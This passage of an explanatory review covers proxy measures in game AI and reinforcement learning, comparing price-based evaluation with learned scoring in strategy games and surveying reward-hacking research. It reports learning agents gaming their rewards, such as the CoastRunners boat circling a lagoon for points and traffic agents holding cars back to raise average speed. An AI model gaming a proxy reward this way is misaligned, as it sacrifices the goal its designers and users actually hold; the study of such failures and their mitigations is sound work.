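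Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest either having the agent leave the omitted attributes as they are, here by never touching the guards, or having the designer keep revising the proxy. When revising, they recommend including the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. With 20 gold in attack, one more gold on attack adds about 0.11 to the value of the position and one more on guards adds about 0.06, so an attack-only proxy is safe for the moment. At 50 gold each they add the same, and the designer has to revise the proxy. Revision works only if the agent changes things slowly enough for somebody to notice. Developers who repair a game's AI between releases are revising its proxy, but the agent plays thousands of complete games between those releases.

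A proxy can also go wrong by rewarding something that is useful only as a means. In the example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent gets a large reward for reaching its final goal but then spends a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The proxy is correct everywhere except at one step on the way to the goal, where it gives a twentieth of the final reward. An agent that maximises this proxy does best by staying at that step forever.

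Suppose a win scores 100 points and the next win takes another 200 turns, so winning earns about 0.5 points a turn. If a proxy also gives 5 points for every turn the agent holds a strong army near the enemy, the agent earns ten times as much by never finishing the game. To stall for this reason, an agent must plan for long-run reward. A hand-designed agent that looks one turn ahead would probably take the 100 points if it could win immediately, but it could still stall if winning required several turns without the bonus.

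### Can a proxy be safe to optimise?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) look for proxies where raising the proxy score can never lower the true score. They call a proxy hackable if, for some pair of policies (complete rules for choosing actions), one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true goal. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

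Their example is a cleaning robot with three rooms, but three enemy units that all cost the same work equally well. Suppose the units' true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, and the agent may be able to destroy any combination of them. The total price of the destroyed units is an unhackable proxy here, because any two units are worth more than the third. If the true values are instead 1, 1.5 and 3, destroying the first two units scores higher on price than destroying only the last, but their true value is 2.5 rather than 3. A proxy can safely ignore differences in true value only if they are too small to outweigh what it counts.

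If the agent may also choose at random between policies, almost no proxy is safe. Suppose three policies have these scores:

| Policy | True score | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| A or C, by the toss of a coin | 5 | 5 |

The proxy ranks A, B and C correctly, but it ranks B above a coin toss between A and C, when the true goal ranks B below it. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent can use every possible policy, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true goal does or give them all the same score. A mixture's score is the weighted average of its policies' scores, so if the proxy places B at a different point between A and C than the true goal does, the two will rank B and some mixture of A and C in opposite orders. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly non-random policies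 does not avoid the problem.

For any finite list of policies that don't all behave the same way, there is a useful unhackable proxy. The proof starts with the true reward and gradually changes it towards one that reverses the order of some pair of policies. Two policies must tie before their order reverses, so stopping at the first tie gives a proxy that no longer distinguishes those two policies but ranks no pair in the wrong order.

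The finite case better fits a hand-designed agent, which usually picks one move from a list. But the theorem shows only that some safe proxy exists, and finding it may require knowing the true goal. Price isn't safe in this sense, because ranking units by price can put the knight above the scout.

Nearly every useful measure is hackable by this standard, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts conflicts even between policies that an agent would never find. They also note that a hackable measure is far from certain to be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical test, in which reward hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy produces a lower true score than a base policy achieves. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes this definition as less strict.

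The agent with 100 options has a hackable proxy, because some options with higher scores are worth less. But choosing by that proxy is worth 1.77 on average, compared with 0 for choosing at random, so it isn't reward hacking under the more practical definition. For a game designer, a sensible base policy is the previous version of the agent.

### Stopping early and choosing less greedily

If optimisation helps at first and then hurts, a designer could stop it in time. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a geometric rule for when to stop. Each policy is a point that records how often the agent takes each action in each situation, and the possible policies form a shape with flat sides. The true goal increases steadily in one direction and the proxy in another, with some angle between them. If the angle is less than 90°, moving straight in the proxy's direction improves both.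 The true goal can start to fall once the agent reaches the edge of the shape and has to turn and follow a side.

In a simplified version, the only two quantities are enemy gold destroyed and the safety of the agent's own leader. The true goal is the sum of the two and the proxy is the gold alone, so the angle between the goal and the proxy is 45°. At first the agent attacks with spare units, which destroys gold without making the leader less safe. Once it runs out of spare units, each further point of gold lowers the leader's safety by two points, so the proxy still rises but the true goal falls by one point.

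To apply the rule, a designer needs an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true goal. The agent should stop when its direction of travel differs from the proxy's by more than 90° minus this limit, or 45° here. When the agent starts to trade safety for gold, its direction changes by about 63°, so it stops just before the true goal would fall. If gaining each point of gold lowered safety by only half a point, the change would be about 27° and the agent would rightly continue.

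The rule works because the angle between the agent's direction and the true goal is at most the sum of the other two angles. As long as that sum is below 90°, the true goal must be rising. In the paper's experiments, the rule prevented a fall in every case, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. It loses reward because it has to allow for every goal within the permitted angle, including ones that nobody holds. If the designer had wanted the leader to take more risks, the agent would have stopped when it should have continued.

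A hand-designed agent scores a list of moves and takes the top one. Its policy doesn't change gradually during play, so there is no process to stop early. The rule applies more naturally to a designer who adjusts an agent's settings step by step. Even then, estimating the angle requires some knowledge of the true goal, and a designer who can measure how often the agent wins can instead stop adjusting when it starts to win less.

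Another approach is to choose less greedily. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduces Jessica Taylor's quantilizer. Taylor is concerned about agents that maximise a formula that leaves out something important, such as a stock-trading agent whose formula counts the money it makes but not whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, a reasonably safe way of choosing actions at random, such as copying the moves of competent players. It ranks these actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping the base distribution's relative probabilities.

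This gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the quality of the proxy. With q = 10%, the agent chooses from a tenth of the base distribution, so no action can become more than ten times as likely as before. In general,

expected harm ≤ (expected harm under the base distribution) ÷ q

where harm is any cost that can't be negative. Suppose competent players expose their leader by mistake on one turn in a thousand. A quantilizer with q = 10% does so on at most one turn in a hundred, even if its formula gives that mistake the highest possible score. An agent that always takes the highest score could make the mistake every time it had the chance.

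The guarantee requires accepting a lower average value. In the normal example, a random choice from the top 10% is worth about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.77 for the best of 100 options. The limit also applies to each decision separately. An agent that makes a mistake on one turn in a hundred, on average, has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 turns, compared with about 10% for the players it copies.

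The base distribution also has to be safe. Choosing at random among 30 legal moves is a poor base, because many of them may be blunders. With q = 10%, the agent would pick at random from the three highest-scoring moves, so if the formula overrates a blunder, the agent could make it a third of the time. Wesnoth's random additions to its recruitment scores also make the agent less greedy, but they don't limit how much more likely a bad recruit becomes.

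### The case that most proxies are benign

A designer could reasonably conclude from this that price is an acceptable measure of a unit's value. Selecting by an imperfect measure usually beats not selecting at all. If the errors are independent, it does no worse on average than choosing at random, however heavy the tails. If they are also light-tailed, the results keep improving as the search gets larger. This can happen even while the correlation between the measure and true value falls among the best options.

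The theorems that predict harm also require conditions that a simple agent doesn't meet. Heavy-tailed errors need either enormous scores or a great many options, and an agent with a fixed price list and 30 moves has neither. The omitted-goal theorem assumes that the agent continues until it has nothing left to gain, but a game ends after a limited number of turns. The unhackability theorem covers any possible conflict, however unlikely. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that practitioners who took some care had usually been able to avoid reward hacking. Kwa and colleagues examined two models that score text and found their scores consistent with light tails.

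Price errors are likely to be small in a popular game, because designers can tell from players' choices which prices are off. Errors in a measure that nobody checks may be larger.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues the opposite for general-purpose AI. It says harmful over-optimisation is plausibly the default under strong optimisation, because the favourable results need narrow conditions that real errors are unlikely to meet. It also says nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The first claim is a judgement about which errors are typical, which the theorems don't settle. The second is harder to dismiss, because in the example with enormous errors, a designer who tested the agent with 10, 30 and 100 options would have seen steady improvement and had no warning of the collapse at 1,000.

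The benign view is mostly right about search for an agent that compares 30 moves. Such an agent's main problem is unlikely to be over-optimisation within a single turn. The view is less convincing about omitted goals, since an agent can leave its leader unguarded through a series of small moves. It is also less convincing about opponents, who can arrange the board so that the highest-priced unit is the worst target. It doesn't address wrong rankings, such as one that places the knight above the scout.

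A designer can test the effect of more search by keeping the formula fixed, letting the agent consider more moves, and counting wins. If the agent wins more often with 300 moves than with 30, the errors from valuing units by price are benign over that range, but they may not be at a million moves.

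## Controlled comparisons of price with other measures in games

A designer can also keep the search fixed and change the scoring formula. Several research groups have compared scoring methods in strategy games since 2014. Few used price as the baseline, and some of the baselines look like price formulas but contain no prices.

In a prediction test, researchers take positions from finished games and count how often a formula correctly predicts the winner. In a playing test, an agent uses the formula to choose its moves, and the researchers count its wins. An agent can still play badly with a formula that predicts well, because it steers towards positions that the formula overrates.

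### Predicting the winner

Erickson and Buro (2014), in *Global State Evaluation in StarCraft*, tested how well they could predict the winner in 391 games between people from amateur StarCraft ladders. They recorded the position every ten seconds and used logistic regression, a standard way to estimate a probability from several measurements, to weight each measurement. They always tested the weights on games they had not used to fit them. A random guess would be right half the time.

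| Measurement | 0–5 minutes | 5–10 minutes | 10–15 minutes | After 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money and income | 54.4% | 57.8% | 63.0% | 64.2% |
| Number of units and buildings of each type | 52.0% | 57.8% | 66.7% | 66.5% |
| Map coverage | 51.3% | 55.2% | 61.5% | 71.4% |
| All of these, plus estimates of skill | 53.8% | 58.7% | 66.4% | 72.6% |

Although none of these measurements is a price, the regression could give each type of unit any weight, including its price. Its accuracy using unit numbers is therefore roughly the best that any fixed price list could achieve on these games by adding up units. Even late in the game, that accuracy is only about two in three.

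When Erickson and Buro repeated the test with larger training sets to keep the regression from fitting noise, the late figure for all measurements fell from 72.6% to 65.2%. However, the lower figure covers only minutes 15 to 20 and leaves out later positions, where the winner is usually clearer. The figure for map coverage alone fell by almost as much, to 64.0%, even though a model with a single weight can hardly fit noise. Most of the fall therefore probably comes from leaving out the later positions.

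Map coverage, the share of the map's walkable squares on which a player has a unit, is the best single predictor late in the game. Erickson and Buro attribute its predictive success to the economy and army that the player built earlier. It would make a bad goal, because an agent told to maximise it could scatter its army across the map, one unit to a square, and lose every fight. Erickson and Buro did not test an agent, so their results concern only prediction.

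Single battles are easier to predict than whole games. Stanescu and colleagues simulated StarCraft battles with seven types of unit and learned a strength for each type, which they put into their version of Lanchester's formula. With strengths learned from ten battles, the formula predicted the winner in 89.8% of 500 new ones, and with strengths learned from 500 battles it predicted 93.2%. An earlier model, which counts ten marines as ten times as strong as one, scored 83.0% and 91.2% with the same amounts of data. Adding up strengths was therefore only two percentage points less accurate when there was plenty of data. The true gap may be larger, because the earlier model was tested on easier battles, with only four types of unit and smaller armies. Both models used strengths learned from battles, which are likely to be more accurate than prices.

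A comparison on microRTS, a small strategy game that researchers use to test AI methods, included a price formula. According to *Online Reinforcement Learning-Based Dynamic Adaptive Evaluation Function for Real-Time Strategy Tasks* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the game's built-in formula gives a player 20 points for each resource in the bank and 10 for each one a worker is carrying. Each unit adds 40 times its price, multiplied by the share of its health remaining.

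Barriga, Stanescu and Buro (2017), in *Combining Strategic Learning and Tactical Search in Real-Time Strategy Games*, compared this formula with three alternatives: the same formula with weights from logistic regression, a Lanchester formula, and a neural network, which learns a large number of internal weights from examples. Only the network's input included each unit's location. The training positions came from 2,190 games on large maps and the test positions from another 262. The network correctly predicted the winner in 95% of the test positions.

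The price formula did badly early in the game because it ignores anything still under construction. Suppose a player spends all 5 of their resources, worth 100 points, on a building. The player's score drops by 100 until the building is finished, and then rises by 200. During construction, a player who is investing sensibly appears to be losing. An agent that looks only a short way ahead would see the drop but not the rise, and might never build anything. Barriga and colleagues found that the learned weights in the other formulas reduced this problem.

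The network's 95% is not comparable with the 72.6% for StarCraft. According to the later journal article, *Improving RTS Game AI by Supervised Policy Learning, Tactical Search*, the training games were between bots supplied with microRTS. Some of these bots always beat certain others. In Barriga and colleagues' tournaments, for example, the bot that builds light units beat the bot that builds ranged units every time. A network can often predict the winner of such a game just by recognising which bots are playing. Recognising the players would not reveal the winner of a StarCraft game between two humans of similar strength.

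### When the formula chooses the moves

The most direct test of price in play comes from Prismata, an online game in which two players take turns buying units and try to destroy all of the opponent's. The game has no chance or hidden information. Its units also have no positions on a map, so a price formula can't go wrong by leaving position out. These features make Prismata a favourable game for valuing units by price.

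Campbell and Churchill (2019), in *Machine Learning State Evaluation in Prismata*, describe how the game's original AI scored a position by adding up the prices of each player's units and comparing the totals. Units cost several kinds of resource, so one of the game's designers gave each resource a value in gold. The publisher asked Campbell and Churchill not to print the exact formula.

The developers then tried scoring positions with playouts. A simple scripted player plays both sides from the position until the game ends, and the position counts as good for whichever side wins. Scoring a position this way took about 100 times as long as adding up prices, but the agent with playouts won more than 65% of games under the same time limit.

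Campbell and Churchill went on to train a neural network on 500,000 games that the best existing AI had played against itself. They gave three agents the same search and one second per turn, changed only the scoring method, and played 6,400 games for each pairing with the network:

| Scoring method | Positions scored per second | Network's score against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of prices | 8,010 | 66.4% |
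| Playouts | 147 | 58.8% |
| Neural network | 1,766 | – |

A draw counts as half a win. Over this many games, the network's lead is too large to be luck, and it won even though the price-based agent evaluated more than four times as many positions. The price-based agent still took about a third of the points against a much more sophisticated scoring method, so the sum of prices is fairly useful.

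The network received little more information than the price formula did. Its input was the number of units of each type, each player's unspent resources and whose turn it was, but not the condition of individual units. Some of its advantage may come from the unspent resources, which the price formula leaves out. The rest must come from learning how units work together. Campbell and Churchill note that one extra point of attack can decide whether a player's last defender survives, and so change the outcome of the game. A sum of prices drops by the same amount whether the player loses the last defender or one of ten.

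All three agents probably used price to generate candidate moves. Small scripts propose ways to handle each phase of the turn, and the search considers only combinations of these proposals rather than every legal move. In Campbell and Churchill's example, the scripts produce 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36 moves. Judging by their names, one script defends to minimize the cost of the units lost, and another uses cost to choose which enemy units to destroy. The experiment therefore shows that price is worse than the network for the final evaluation, but price may still be a good way to suggest moves.

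None of the agents learned during play, so none could discover and exploit a weakness in the price formula. Campbell and Churchill wrote in 2019 that expert human players easily beat the existing AI on its hardest setting. A person might well have beaten the price-based agent by more than the network did.

In StarCraft, Stanescu and colleagues put their Lanchester formula into UAlbertaBot, a program that had until then simulated each battle to decide whether to attack or retreat. They compared three versions, each of which played 200 games against each of six opponents:

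| Basis for attacking or retreating | Average share of games won |
|---|---|
| Simulated battles | 60.8% |
| Lanchester formula, strengths from damage and health | 63.9% |
| Lanchester formula, strengths learned for each opponent | 69.7% |

The gap of about three points between simulation and the basic formula could be luck. The learned strengths have a clearer lead, but most of their advantage over the basic strengths comes from one opponent, MooseBot, against which the win rate rose from 69% to 93%. Without MooseBot, the average win rate rises only from 62.9% to 65.0%.

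Learning a separate set of strengths for each opponent lets the formula account for skill. A marine counts for more if the opponent controls marines well, which no price list can reflect. But this experiment's baseline is simulation, so it doesn't test price. UAlbertaBot also builds only one type of combat unit, so it never has to compare unit types within its own army.

Yang and colleagues did play the price formula against a Lanchester formula, in microRTS. They put each into three planning programs that look ahead in different ways, and also tried a version of each formula that adjusts its own weights during the game. Their Lanchester formula adds up the strengths of a player's units and multiplies the total by the number of units to the power 0.7, so doubling an army of identical units makes it about 3.2 times as strong. The figures are average scores on three maps, where 0.5 means winning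 as often as losing:

| Planning program | Price | Price, self-adjusting | Lanchester | Lanchester, self-adjusting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDABCD | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| IDRTMinimax | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Portfolio | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

With fixed weights, the Lanchester formula scored higher than price in all three programs. Its lead was large in IDRTMinimax but small enough in the other two that luck could explain much of it. How much a formula helps therefore depends partly on the search that uses it, so a designer who tested only one planning program could misjudge the formula's importance.

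Yang and colleagues also tested a version of the price formula that multiplies price by the square root of the fraction of health remaining. A unit at half health then counts for 71% of its price, as the square law implies, instead of 50%. This version scored 0.32, 0.27 and 0.28, no better than the plain price formula in any of the programs, although in theory it is an improvement.

The self-adjusting versions are harder to interpret. Each time the program scores a position, it gives a type of unit more weight if that type's points have gone up since the last scoring. This feedback does not measure who is winning, and it reinforces itself because a higher weight produces more points. Yet the self-adjusting version beat the fixed one in every case, and in two of the three programs, adding self-adjustment to the price formula helped more than switching to Lanchester did.

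Yang and colleagues explain the improvement as adaptation to changing battlefield conditions, but they did not isolate the cause. Including a version whose weights drift at random would have tested whether the direction of the adjustments matters. The six versions also played only each other, so the scores don't show how the self-adjusting formulas would do against a different kind of player.

### Accuracy against speed

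Price formulas are fast, and an agent with a fast formula can look further ahead. Barriga and colleagues measured this trade-off with the Lanchester formula and the neural network, but not with the price formula. The Lanchester formula scores a position in 2.7 microseconds, while the network takes 2,574, almost a thousand times as long. They put both into Puppet Search, a program that looks ahead by repeatedly choosing among four scripted strategies.

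With 100 milliseconds for each step of the game, the agent with the network won 59.2% of its games against the agent with the Lanchester formula. When both had to look exactly four choices ahead, however long it took, the agent with the network won 80%. Its slowness therefore lowered its win rate by about 20 percentage points under the time limit.

A formula that is a thousand times faster lets a search that examines everything look only about five choices further ahead. With four strategies to choose from, five more choices multiply the number of positions by 4⁵ = 1,024. The actual program skips unpromising options, which makes speed more valuable, but it also spends time simulating the game between choices, and a faster formula doesn't shorten that.

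The same reasoning applies to Prismata. The price-based agent scored 54 times as many positions as the one with playouts. With 36 possible moves per turn, a full search could use that speed to look only about one turn further ahead, and the extra speed did not make up for the cruder scoring. Campbell and Churchill ran their network on a single processor core and expected better results from graphics hardware.

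Yang and colleagues argue that neural networks are too slow for real-time games, and present their self-adjusting formulas, which add at most about 6% to the computing time, as a practical compromise. But the network in Barriga and colleagues' test beat a much faster formula in the same game with the same 100 milliseconds per step. Yang and colleagues did not include a network in their tournament, so their results don't show that their formulas are better than one. Their work shows that researchers were still trying to improve simple price formulas in 2025.

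Another practical advantage of price is that it needs no training. Prismata's developers change the properties of units every few months, and Churchill and Buro, in *Hierarchical Portfolio Search*, stress that an AI for such a game has to keep working when they do. A network may need new training after each change. Campbell and Churchill's took nearly 19 hours to train, not counting the half a million games it learned from. A price formula uses the new prices immediately, though an agent using it will play badly if the designers have misjudged them.

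In *Learning Map-Independent Evaluation Functions for Real-Time Strategy Games*, Yang and Ontanon found that what a network learned from a few maps of one size carried over when they used it to guide a search on larger maps. A designer who adds maps therefore may not need to train a new network each time.

### Working out prices from simulated games

If the prices are wrong, a designer can also keep the formula and correct the prices. In *STEP*, Long, Perez-Liebana and Samothrakis tried to calculate correct prices from the results of simulated games. They built a turn-based game called Wizard Wars, in which armies of dwarves, elves and orcs each have four types of unit and a king. A player whose king dies loses. AI agents with aggressive, balanced and defensive styles played 172,800 games with randomly chosen armies.

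Long and colleagues then used linear regression to estimate how much each unit adds to the chance of winning. They scored a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and multiplied the resulting weights by 100 to get prices. In one set of results an elven elite unit costs 17, so adding one raises the expected result by about 0.17. A price estimated this way is much closer to the true goal than one based on damage and health, because it comes directly from wins and losses, but it is still an average over many armies and opponents.

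Long and colleagues tried three kinds of regression. Plain least squares finds the weights that best fit the results, without allowing negative prices. An elastic net also penalises large weights, and a bounded elastic net replaces any negative weight with zero in each pairing of armies. They ran all three again on "equilibrated" data, which keeps only armies that a sensible player might choose, for a total of six methods.

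To test each set of prices, they gave every army a budget of 60 points and measured the balance loss, which is roughly how far the win rates between different armies typically are from 50%. They also asked three amateur or professional game designers to set prices after reading a description of the game:

| Source of the prices | Balance loss |
|---|---|
| No prices | 9.03 |
| Least squares | 10.13 |
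| Elastic net | 10.58 |
| Bounded elastic net | 10.18 |
| Least squares, equilibrated | 4.86 |
| Elastic net, equilibrated | 9.65 |
| Bounded elastic net, equilibrated | 9.84 |
| Designer 1 | 16.40 |
| Designer 2 | 15.62 |
| Designer 3 | 9.61 |

One method cut the imbalance almost in half. The other five methods and all three designers' prices made the game slightly less balanced than having no prices. The designers also disagreed widely, pricing the elves' ranged unit at 8, 4 and 10. In a real project they would have tested and revised their prices, so this shows only that a designer's first guess can be poor. An agent that values units by price would misjudge them wherever the prices are wrong.

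The one good method's success isn't just luck in the games, since the standard errors of its win rates are only about half a percentage point. However, some of the improvement may come from the size of the armies and not from better relative prices. In the games without prices, an army had up to three units of each type, while armies bought with a budget could have five. The methods also produce different overall price levels. One elven unit of each type costs 43 points in total with plain least squares and 24 with the equilibrated version, so the same budget buys almost twice as many elves.

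Wizard Wars also has counters, which no fixed price can fully reflect. An attack does damage equal to the attacker's strength minus the target's armour. An orc melee unit has a strength of 4 and a dwarven elite unit has armour of 4, so the orc can't hurt it without help. Some elven units ignore armour, so the same armour doesn't protect against them.

Long and colleagues tested how far prices could compensate for badly designed units by making the dwarves' melee unit far too strong and the elves' ranged unit far too weak. Plain least squares raised the price of the dwarf unit from 7 to 22 and cut that of the elf unit from 10 to 4. Even so, the best of the six methods reduced the balance loss only from 24.55 to 19.74. In games between two armies of the same kind, the player who moved first won more often with every set of prices. Long and colleagues concluded that fixing such problems may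 require changing the rules.

They used the prices to choose armies and did not test them inside an agent's evaluation function.

### A game in which prices add up

Nobody knows the right prices in Wizard Wars, so it is hard to tell whether a method has found them. Long and colleagues therefore created STEP, a framework that replaces the battle with a calculation. Each unit has a known strength, and in their tests the program added up the strengths on each side. If red has 7 points and blue has 15, the result is (7 − 15) ÷ 22 = −0.36. The program then adds a random number, normally between −0.1 and 0.1. A result close to zero is a draw. Otherwise, the sign decides the winner, which is blue in this example.

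In this artificial game, the ranking of the methods reversed. Without prices, the balance loss was about 30. The three methods that use all the data brought it below 10 and improved little after about 2,100 games. Their prices came close to the true strengths. The equilibrated methods did badly, and more data made them worse. They seem to have overcorrected, since the side that used to lose now won almost every game.

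Unit strengths in STEP add up by design, as the regression assumes. When this assumption holds, ordinary regression finds good prices quickly. The same methods did not improve Wizard Wars, where units heal one another, reinforce one another's armour and counter particular enemies. This suggests that the methods struggled there mainly because no price list fits every army, rather than because data was short. Long and colleagues offer a related explanation for the equilibrated methods' results, that STEP may be too simple to contain the bad combinations of units those methods are meant to filter out.

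The reversal also shows the risk of choosing the best of several methods from tests on a single game. A designer who had tested all six only on Wizard Wars would have picked equilibrated least squares, a poor choice for a game like STEP.

In a final experiment, Long and colleagues increased the random number that STEP adds to each result. The balance loss fell quickly for every method, while the estimated prices moved further from the true strengths. This happened because chance was deciding more of the games, which brings every army's win rate closer to 50%. Balance loss is itself a proxy, and a designer could reduce it almost to zero by deciding each game with a coin toss.

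## Experiments with systems trained on a proxy reward

A person who wanted a balanced game would reject the coin toss at once, but a program that keeps adjusting itself as long as its score improves could end up with it, because only the score guides its changes.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and changes its policy so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. People usually still write the reward, which can be as crude as a price list, but training searches for high scores far more strongly than a hand-designed agent does. One learning agent for microRTS, the small research game described earlier, used networks of around 5 million adjustable weights and trained for 1.5 billion steps of play.

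### Price as a training reward in microRTS

*A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS* (Goodfriend, 2024) describes RAISocketAI, which in 2023 became the first deep reinforcement learning agent to win the microRTS competition. Its true goal was easy to express as a reward for winning and a penalty for losing. But a game on the largest competition map lasts about 3,500 steps, and an agent early in training acts almost at random and seldom wins, so this reward alone gives it very little to learn from. According to *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026), learning in microRTS often needs intermediate rewards to get started.

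Designers call this reward shaping. MicroRTS-Py, a training library from 2021, gives 10 points for a win, 4 for producing a combat unit and 1 for gathering a resource, so three combat units earn more than a victory. Goodfriend trained RAISocketAI on three rewards:

- a shaped reward much like the one in MicroRTS-Py, except that a combat unit earned more the longer it took to build, which favoured expensive units
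- a reward for winning or losing, given only at the end
- the difference between the two sides' units, measured by cost.

For each reward, the program estimated how much better an action had turned out than expected. It then added the estimates using weights that changed on a schedule. The shaped reward had the most weight early in training, and the reward for winning had nearly all of it by the end.

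Suppose that an attack sacrifices an expensive unit but makes a win more likely, with estimates of −0.3 for cost and +0.4 for winning. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the total is −0.24 + 0.08 = −0.16, so training discourages the attack. In the later phase, when only winning counts, the total is +0.4 and training encourages it. The agent therefore first learns not to waste units, and can later learn when sacrificing one helps it win.

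A designer can also limit the damage by rewarding changes in the agent's lead in unit prices instead of the lead itself. If the lead goes from s₀ to s₁ to s₂, the rewards are s₁ − s₀ and s₂ − s₁, which add up to the final lead minus the starting one. An agent can't get more reward by standing still with a large army or by repeatedly losing and regaining the same lead. It could still delay a win to finish with a bigger army. The designer can remove that incentive by counting the lead as zero once the game is over, because the rewards then add up to −s₀ whatever the agent does. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping of this general form leaves the best policy unchanged, though the prices still affect how fast the agent learns.

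Goodfriend's results give little support for using price as a reward. The first version of RAISocketAI won 91% of its games against a standard set of opponents but only 20% against CoacAI, the 2020 competition winner. Three further rounds of training raised its win rate to 98% overall and to about 90% against both CoacAI and Mayari, the 2021 winner. Two of these rounds relied mainly on the reward for winning. But the agent was also practising against CoacAI and Mayari by then, so the improvement may have come more from that practice than from the reward.

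When Goodfriend trained networks for larger maps, he mostly left out the cost-based reward because it "didn't help train the base model". He gives no figures for this. The new networks won only 40% of their games, but they also had a different design and less training, so this doesn't show that they needed the cost-based reward.

His training log from 2023, *MicroRTS Additional Rewards and Observations*, lists code changes relevant to the same question. One added a check that the score, based on cost and hit points, always had the same sign as the result. Goodfriend then made an exception for draws, which can end with one side ahead on score. Finally, he changed the check from an error to a warning, presumably because it had failed again. The score and the result are most likely to agree at the end of a game, because a player normally loses microRTS by losing everything.

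In later work Goodfriend dropped both price-based rewards. He trained networks to imitate Mayari, then improved them by reinforcement learning with only the reward for winning. They won 88% of their games in the same benchmark, the same share as RAISocketAI. Imitation let the networks win some games early in training, which had been the purpose of the price-based rewards.

Training on the true goal didn't always help, either. On the largest map, the imitating network beat CoacAI in 20% of games and Mayari in 40%. After further training for wins alone, these rates fell to 0% and 5%. A proxy reward can't explain this drop, since the reward contained none. Goodfriend points to the length of the games and the enormous number of possible positions. When a learning agent plays badly, researchers need to rule out poor learning before they blame its reward.

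### Boats, traffic and text, 2016–2022

In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a well-known case of a learning agent exploiting a game's score. The agent was trained on the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, which people play by trying to finish the race quickly. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI used those points as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it circled and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored about 20% more on average than human players.

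Under this score, the boat could go round a loop in the lagoon and collect the same points each time, because the targets reappeared. Rewarding changes in a lead avoids this weakness.

In 2022, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt tested whether more capable agents exploit faulty rewards more. They built nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to an epidemic, managing blood glucose and playing an Atari game. They varied the agents' capability, for example by using larger networks or longer training. More capable agents often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. In some cases the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold.

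In one traffic task, the true goal was a short average journey time and the proxy was a high average speed. Larger networks learned to hold cars back on a slip road so that traffic on the main road could stay fast. In an invented example with 20 cars, letting everyone merge might slow them all to 25 metres per second. If the agent instead stops two cars and the other 18 travel at 30, the average speed rises to 27, but two drivers never arrive. A less capable agent might not find this policy, and a designer who tested only that agent would have no reason to change the reward.

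*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2022) traced how the true reward rose and then fell as a language model was optimised against a proxy. Companies often train language models with a reward model, a network that learns to predict which answers people prefer. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used one large reward model to represent the true goal. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements to serve as proxies, then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning instead trains the language model itself to produce answers with higher proxy scores.

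They measured optimisation by how far the resulting answers had moved from the original model's. Their distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The change in true reward closely followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes how fast the true reward rises at first and β how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. Both vary with the method and the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), halfway to the point where the gain is gone. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks about 37% of the way to its own such point.

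For best-of-n selection, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows very slowly with n. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the curve gives:

| Answers compared | Distance d | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 1.56 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 1.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

Performance peaks at about 1,400 answers, and even at a million the program does much better than without selection. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its starting point, so it can more easily reach the part of its curve where performance falls.

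Larger proxy models allowed the true reward to reach a higher peak, so a better measure helped. Gao and colleagues also tried the usual safeguard, a penalty on the divergence. The penalised models did no better on the true reward at a given divergence, so the penalty worked much like stopping early. These experiments did not test whether the large reward model agreed with people, because its scores were used as the true reward.

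### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan proposed a different penalty in *Correlated Proxies*. The penalty builds on their definition of reward hacking, which compares the agent with a reference policy, such as the behaviour of competent people. The definition covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces.

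It therefore leaves out proxies that were useless from the start. But the correlation becomes weaker evidence as the agent does more things that the reference policy rarely does.

Their theory puts a limit on the damage. Let r be the correlation, and measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy. The part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain then has a variance of 1 − r². Let D be the chi-squared divergence. To calculate it, take how many times as likely the new policy makes each situation and action, subtract 1, square the result, and average over the reference policy. The unexplained part can raise the proxy score by at most √((1 − r²)D), so

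gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)D)) ÷ r

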